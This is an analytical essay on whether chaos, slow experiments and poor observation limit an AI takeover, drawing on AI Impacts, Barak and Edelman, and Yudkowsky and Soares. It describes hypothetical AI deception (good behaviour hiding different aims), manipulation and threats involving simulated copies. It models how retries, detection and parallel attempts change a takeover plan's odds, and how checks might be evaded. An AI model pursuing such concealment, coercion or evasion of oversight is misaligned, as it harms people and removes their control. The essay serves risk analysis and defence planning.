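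In a gradual transfer of power, people hand decisions to AI systems because the systems do the work well. The systems need no secret facts or long forecasts, and each new task gives them more data. The slowness of experiments does not protect people either. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* points out that an AI would have billions of years to carry out its plans once people had permanently lost control.

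In this scenario, poor observation mainly harms people. They need to know whether the systems share their aims, but a system that does may behave for years exactly like one that is waiting for an opportunity to pursue different aims. During that time, good behaviour doesn't change the odds between the two explanations, just as the patient records could not show whether the gene or the disease came first. People would need a different kind of evidence, such as signs of a system's aims in its internal workings.

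People could also use a superintelligence to seize power. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, from Forethought, lists this as a separate risk from takeover by the AI itself. A government that controlled a superintelligence might already own secret records, laboratories and satellites, so it would start with far more information than an AI system acting alone.

### Safety arguments that chaos affects

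AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) examines which arguments for concern about AI depend on predicting something unpredictable. It starts with a story that circulates among people who worry about AI. An AI locked in a box says something that slightly changes its listener's tone of voice in the next conversation, which sets off a chain of events that ends with deadly machines. AI Impacts calls such a plan ridiculous because the chain would pass through an unpredictable system at some point. It also says that it found no written example of the story and that few people's concern depends on it.

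These limits affect two more serious arguments. The first is that a superintelligence could far exceed human ability, which is doubtful for any task that requires predicting a chaotic system. The second is that a superintelligence with a whole brain emulation, a detailed computer simulation of a particular person's brain, could try thousands of messages on it and send the real person the one that worked best.

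AI Impacts doubts that this is possible. Single neurons and small networks of them can behave chaotically, and small errors in their state typically grow 2.7-fold in less than a second. Where a brain is chaotic, AI Impacts estimates that even the best physically possible copy would behave differently from the original after about a second. Greater precision would extend this only slightly, since an error of one part in a million would grow as large as the signal in 14 such periods, or less than 14 seconds. Nobody knows how much of human behaviour depends on this chaos, because researchers can rarely tell chaos from noise in recordings of whole brains.

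The argument gives good reason to doubt that a superintelligence could control one person exactly over a long period, but much less reason to doubt that it could persuade people in ordinary ways, which requires only the odds that a message will work. A persuader could run an imperfect simulation a thousand times and count the outcomes, much as forecasters run many versions of a storm. AI Impacts accepts that the statistics of behaviour may be predictable, though it warns that they could also shift chaotically. Large language models already persuade people in experiments without simulating anyone's neurons.

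AI Impacts also discusses a scenario in which an AI threatens to create many simulated copies of a person and torture them unless the person obeys. The person might obey for fear of being one of the copies. If accurate copies are impossible, the AI could not carry out the threat, but a person who believed they were possible might still obey.

The difficulty of emulating brains once seemed a reason to doubt that anyone could build human-level AI. AI Impacts notes that researchers had known the wiring of a worm's 302 neurons since 1986 and still could not simulate the worm's behaviour. This difficulty matters less now, because AI companies have made rapid progress without copying a brain.

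AI Impacts qualifies its argument about headroom in three ways. Chaos is hard to prove in a system with many variables, engineers can sometimes remove it or make it irrelevant, and a controller can sometimes choose which pattern it follows. AI Impacts therefore expects fewer systems to be truly unpredictable than chaotic.

### Short-term and long-term goals

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman draw a stronger conclusion from unpredictability. They argue that an AI capable of long-term plans would not have a decisive advantage over people who use AI systems with only short-term goals. They accept that AI will surpass people in many technical fields, and assume for the sake of argument that someone builds an AI that can plan for the long term.

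Barak and Edelman call a goal short-term if it yields a product that others can judge on its own merits, such as a bridge design or a piece of software. A long-term goal, such as maximising a company's value over ten years, requires a strategy that nobody can assess with confidence until it has been carried out. They imagine two competing companies, one with a human chief executive who has AI engineers and advisers, and the other run entirely by AI. Both have equally good engineering, so the AI executive can gain an advantage only through better strategy. They expect that advantage to be small because events several years away are hard to predict.

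The evidence comes from the test scores of Swedish men at army enlistment, on a scale where the average is 5 and the standard deviation about 2.

| Occupation | Average score |
|---|---|
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 5.8 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 6.2 |
| Mayors | 6.2 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 |
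| Economists | 7.0 |
| Doctors | 7.4 |

Barak and Edelman reason that if leadership depended mainly on processing information, companies and countries would choose leaders from the top 0.1 percent in that ability. But doctors score higher than mayors on cognitive tests.

The scores only weakly support the conclusion. Among chief executives they rise with the size of the company, which suggests that intelligence still helps with large and complicated decisions. AI Impacts points out that leaders also need other qualities, such as charm, that few people combine all of them, and that good rules of thumb for an unpredictable world are hard to find. Differences among people also can't show what would happen far above the human range. AI Impacts thinks Barak and Edelman have shown that the gap may be smaller than expected, but not that it is close to zero.

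A reader of the original essay also objected that an AI would need only one long-term strategy that worked, so Barak and Edelman would have to rule out every such strategy. Their comparison is still useful because it identifies the right opponent. A superintelligence would face people equipped with AI tools, as long as those tools did what their users wanted.

### Yudkowsky and Soares on slow experiments

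In *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, an online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares answer the objection that an AI would have to wait for experiments. They concede that minds that think a thousand times faster than people would not necessarily produce technology a thousand times faster. Waiting for results would then take up most of the time, as in Amdahl's law.

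They then argue that thinking can replace much of the waiting. A better reasoner may find the answer in old observations, or devise a faster test that is just as reliable. It can combine several experiments in one and work out what the complicated results mean, or build equipment that runs tests without waiting for people. It can also run many quick, unreliable tests at once. If each gives the right answer 70 percent of the time and their errors are independent, the majority of 21 tests is right about 97 percent of the time. But if all 21 use the same misleading kind of cell, they may all be wrong.

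A superintelligence could also skip the test and build something that works whichever theory is true. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of GPS satellites, which had one clock setting that used Einstein's theory and one that did not. This takes little extra work when there is one open question with two possible answers. With three open questions and ten possible answers to each, a device would have to work under 1,000 combinations.

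The Human Genome Project is their example of people removing bottlenecks. Its planners expected it to take 15 years and $3 billion. It finished two years early and $300 million under budget, and better methods let it do most of the mapping in its last two years. Saving two years out of 15 is modest, but methods kept improving, and laboratories can now read a human genome in about a day. The example supports both sides, because experiments became much faster, but only after decades of building and testing instruments.

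Space probes show how engineers behave when tests are expensive. Yudkowsky and Soares note that engineers check a probe far more carefully than ordinary software, pack it with as many experiments as possible, and make its instruments adjustable from Earth. Careful planning gets more from each mission, but the probe must still make the journey, which took New Horizons nine and a half years to Pluto.

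Einstein completed general relativity in 1915, and astronomers first tested it on new data at the eclipse of 1919. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this wait did not delay real progress, because the theory already explained the drift in Mercury's orbit. Scientists gave that evidence less credit because the measurements were older than the theory. Yudkowsky and Soares regard this rule as protection against hindsight and cheating. They are right that the order doesn't matter in Bayesian updating, as long as nobody adjusted the theory to fit the data. But the evidence came from decades of astronomers' measurements. The case shows that existing records may already contain an answer, but it doesn't show how to find one when they don't.

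Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that the need for experiments will slow an AI much less than people intuitively expect. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a superintelligence would be limited to the present pace of research, but it does not establish that new physical technology could arrive within days. They give no figure for the remaining delay.

### A plan with twenty steps

Suppose a takeover plan has twenty steps, each of which succeeds 90 percent of the time, independently of the others. All twenty succeed together with a probability of

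0.9²⁰ = 0.12

A plan built from reliable steps would therefore fail seven times out of eight. Now suppose that the planner can try each step once more if it fails. Both attempts fail only 1 percent of the time, so the plan succeeds with a probability of

0.99²⁰ = 0.82

The ability to try again matters more here than the reliability of any single attempt. But people may notice a failed attempt and stop the whole plan. If they do so with probability q, each step, with one retry allowed, succeeds with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × (1 − q) × 0.9.

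| Chance that people notice a failure | Plan succeeds with one retry per step | Plan succeeds with unlimited retries |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 82% | 100% |
| 10% | 68% | 80% |
| 20% | 57% | 64% |
| 50% | 32% | 34% |
| 100% | 12% | 12% |

If people notice half of all failures, even unlimited retries raise the chance of success only from 32 to 34 percent. Vermeer and colleagues think an AI would need four things to cause extinction: concealment, the aim of causing it, control of the relevant physical systems, and the ability to keep going without human support.

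Missing information has a similar effect, because it makes retries fail for the same reason as the first attempt. If half of all failures come from a fact the planner does not know and cannot learn by failing, a single retry can fix only the other half. The chance of success is then 32 percent, even if nobody notices anything.

A capable planner would look for a shorter plan. A five-step plan with one retry per step would succeed 75 percent of the time, even if people noticed half of the failures. Several AI systems might also make separate attempts. If ten each had a 12 percent chance of success, at least one would succeed 73 percent of the time, unless an early failure led people to stop the rest. Arguments that a takeover is unlikely because it has many steps therefore depend on assumptions about retries, detection and alternatives, none of which anyone has measured.

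### Doing better than an opponent

The main counterargument about these limits is that a superintelligence only has to do better than its opponents, who face the same chaos, noisy sensors and slow experiments. Suppose one army can forecast fog ten days ahead and its enemy twelve. Neither can usefully predict the weather three weeks ahead, but only the enemy can plan an attack for a foggy morning eleven days away.

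Small advantages add up in repeated contests. A trader with a 51 percent chance of winning any single bet has about a 98 percent chance of finishing ahead after 10,000 independent, equal bets. Relative advantage therefore matters most where an AI can compete many times and survive its losses, as in business, research or politics.

Being more capable than an opponent is not enough to win when the status quo favours the defender, who then only has to avoid losing. *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario* uses the example of StarCraft, a computer strategy game. A superintelligence might easily win from an equal start, but a small change in the starting position could make victory impossible. Nuclear deterrence is the most important real case. Sam Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that the US economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet the US can put only limited pressure on Russia on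 matters Russia considers vital. A commentary from LawAI adds that nuclear weapons and missiles can work with 1950s technology, so a state doesn't need advanced AI to keep its deterrent.

Cost also favours the defender at present. In an example from Pimpale, a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor $10 million. Suppose the defender has 1,000 missiles, worth $1 billion, and each interceptor has an independent 55 percent chance of stopping a missile. Twelve interceptors per missile would give the attacker a 93 percent chance of stopping all of them, at a cost of $120 billion. If AI reduced the price of an interceptor to $100,000, the same number of interceptors would cost $1.2 billion. The defender's advantage would almost disappear, though decoys or a shared fault in the interceptors could restore it.

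The defender may be too slow to respond. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) notes that construction of the US Navy's first Columbia-class submarine formally began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, with the class due to serve until late in the century. AI might find a weakness in such a submarine long before the navy could replace it. But AI could also help the defender hide. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* describes the researcher Edward Geist's view that AI may make military deception more effective and so act as a "fog of war machine".

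The difficulty of finding submarines protects against a successful disarming strike, but fear of losing the ability to retaliate could still cause a nuclear war. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that states with less confidence in their second-strike capability are more likely to use AI in dangerous ways, such as by automating their warning systems. In 1983 a Soviet system falsely reported an American attack, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged that it was an error. A frightened state might remove the person who could make that judgement. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that military decisions made with AI could also raise the risk of a major war.

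Poor observation helps whichever side can succeed with one thing its opponent missed. In a nuclear attack this is the defender, because the attacker has to find almost every weapon the defender could retaliate with. Cyberattacks favor the attacker, who needs only one serious gap, while the defender has to find and close them all. Doctors have a similar problem with an outbreak, which they have to notice early, wherever it begins.

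### Checkpoints and added time

If an attacker needs particular data, equipment or measurements, people can protect those resources. Luuk recommends keeping critical knowledge in separate compartments and restricting which actions an AI system may take. For the most dangerous actions, Luuk wants architectures that "put physics in the loop", for example by requiring physical keys and approvals from several people. An AI that had manipulated one employee would still lack the other approvals. Luuk warns that commercial pressure works against such checks because they slow everyone down. An AI might also find a way around the checks. If every complex system contained a flaw that a superintelligence could exploit in time, these controls would fail, and safety would depend on giving the AI acceptable aims. Luuk replies that the existence of such a flaw has to be shown for each system.

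Restricting data is useful only while the information is hard to find or infer elsewhere. Nobody can withdraw what is already public, and a superintelligence might reconstruct a missing result from related ones. Laboratories and factories are harder to replace. Companies that make biological materials can check their customers and orders, and operators of automated laboratories can keep records and require a person's approval for dangerous work. These measures are much less effective if one supplier ignores them.

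Sensors can make concealment harder. Vermeer recommends better surveillance for pandemics and restrictions on powerful greenhouse gases, since a few hundred million tonnes of the worst ones could make the Earth uninhabitable. Atmospheric monitoring can detect far smaller amounts. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned gas, had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, and others later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Releasing 300 million tonnes over ten years would mean 30 million tonnes a year, more than 2,000 times the CFC-11 increase. In the twenty-step example, raising the chance of noticing a failure from 10 to 50 percent cuts the plan's chance of success from 68 to 32 percent, but only if someone acts on the warning.

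Some sensors increase danger. A network that could follow every missile submarine would weaken deterrence even if its owner never meant to attack. Pimpale suggests that a treaty could limit satellite constellations and interceptors, but doubts that the leading state would have a reason to sign.

Delay helps only if people use the time to prepare. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that rapid progress will leave no time for long deliberation or slow trial and error, so preparation has to come first. Defenders need experiments too, for example to test a vaccine or a method for checking an AI's aims. Suppose a danger would arrive in three years, slow experiments postpone it to five, and a defence takes four years to develop. If people start now, they will be ready a year before the danger arrives, but if they wait two years to see whether it is real, they will be a year late.
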